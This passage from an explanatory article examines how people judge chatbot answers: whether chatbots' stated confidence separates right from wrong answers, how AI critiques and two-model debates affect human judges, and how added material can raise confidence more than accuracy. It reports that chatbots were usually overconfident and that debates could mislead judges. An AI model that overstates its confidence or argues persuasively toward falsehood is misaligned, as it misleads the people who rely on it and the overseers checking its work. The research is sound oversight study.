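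A display that gives only the chatbot's overall accuracy, such as "85%" beside every answer, can correct people's average confidence but doesn't show them which answers to check. A display can do that only if its numbers are lower for false answers than for true ones.

Chatbots have often failed to provide such numbers when asked. In the trivia game, Cash and colleagues compared each chatbot's stated confidence with its results. The chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 65% for Claude Sonnet, 62% for Gemini, 57% for ChatGPT and 48% for Claude Haiku, where 50% is what guessing would produce. On the university questions, the chance was between 52% and 58% for all four.

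The researchers deliberately chose questions whose answers were hard or impossible to look up, so stated confidence may be more useful for ordinary questions. In Bittel's article, Cash suggests asking a chatbot how confident it is, because low stated confidence is a good sign that the answer can't be trusted. For the trivia questions, his own figures support this only weakly. Trusting an answer because the chatbot states high confidence is riskier, since the chatbots were usually overconfident and readers may not check a false answer that comes with a high confidence rating.

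### Critiques and debates

An AI can also help a judge by looking for mistakes in an answer. This is like writing down a reason against one's own choice, except that the AI supplies the reason. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study did much better when they reviewed an AI's objections and evidence than when they checked claims on their own.

A critic that objects to everything could make judges more suspicious without making them better at telling true answers from false ones. Judge B from the first section catches 75% of false answers and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If critiques raise these figures to 90% and 30%, B catches more errors, but B's d′ falls slightly, from 1.96 to 1.81. Out of 1,000 answers from a chatbot that is right 98% of the time, B would wrongly reject 294 true ones instead of 98.

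In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers, so the judge hears objections to both. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a long story, but the judges saw only the question, two possible answers, and the debaters' arguments and quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

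This is a large gain in accuracy, but it doesn't by itself show that judges knew when a debate had misled them. If their confidence had risen from 65% to 98%, their overconfidence would have doubled from 5 points to 10. Judges would still have made far fewer mistakes, so the debate might be worthwhile, but they would be less likely to check the mistakes that remained. The debates also had an advantage over many chatbot conversations, because one of the two answers was always right and the story contained the evidence.

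Experiments that measure both accuracy and confidence show that additional information can raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. In Sun and colleagues' study, a language model's answers had this effect. Stone and Opel describe a 1965 study in which psychologists and students answered questions about a man as they read more about his life. Their confidence kept rising, but their accuracy hardly changed. A long debate or a detailed critique could have the same effect if judges take the amount of material as a sign of how much they know.

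Overconfident people may also ignore help that would make them more accurate. In three experiments by Sieck and Arkes, people used five facts about each prospective juror to judge whether that juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could see the predictions of a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time, but they rarely looked. They were less accurate than the equation and highly overconfident. Neither learning the right answers nor ordinary feedback on their calibration reduced their overconfidence. More intensive calibration feedback did, and people who received it consulted the equation more often and made better judgments.
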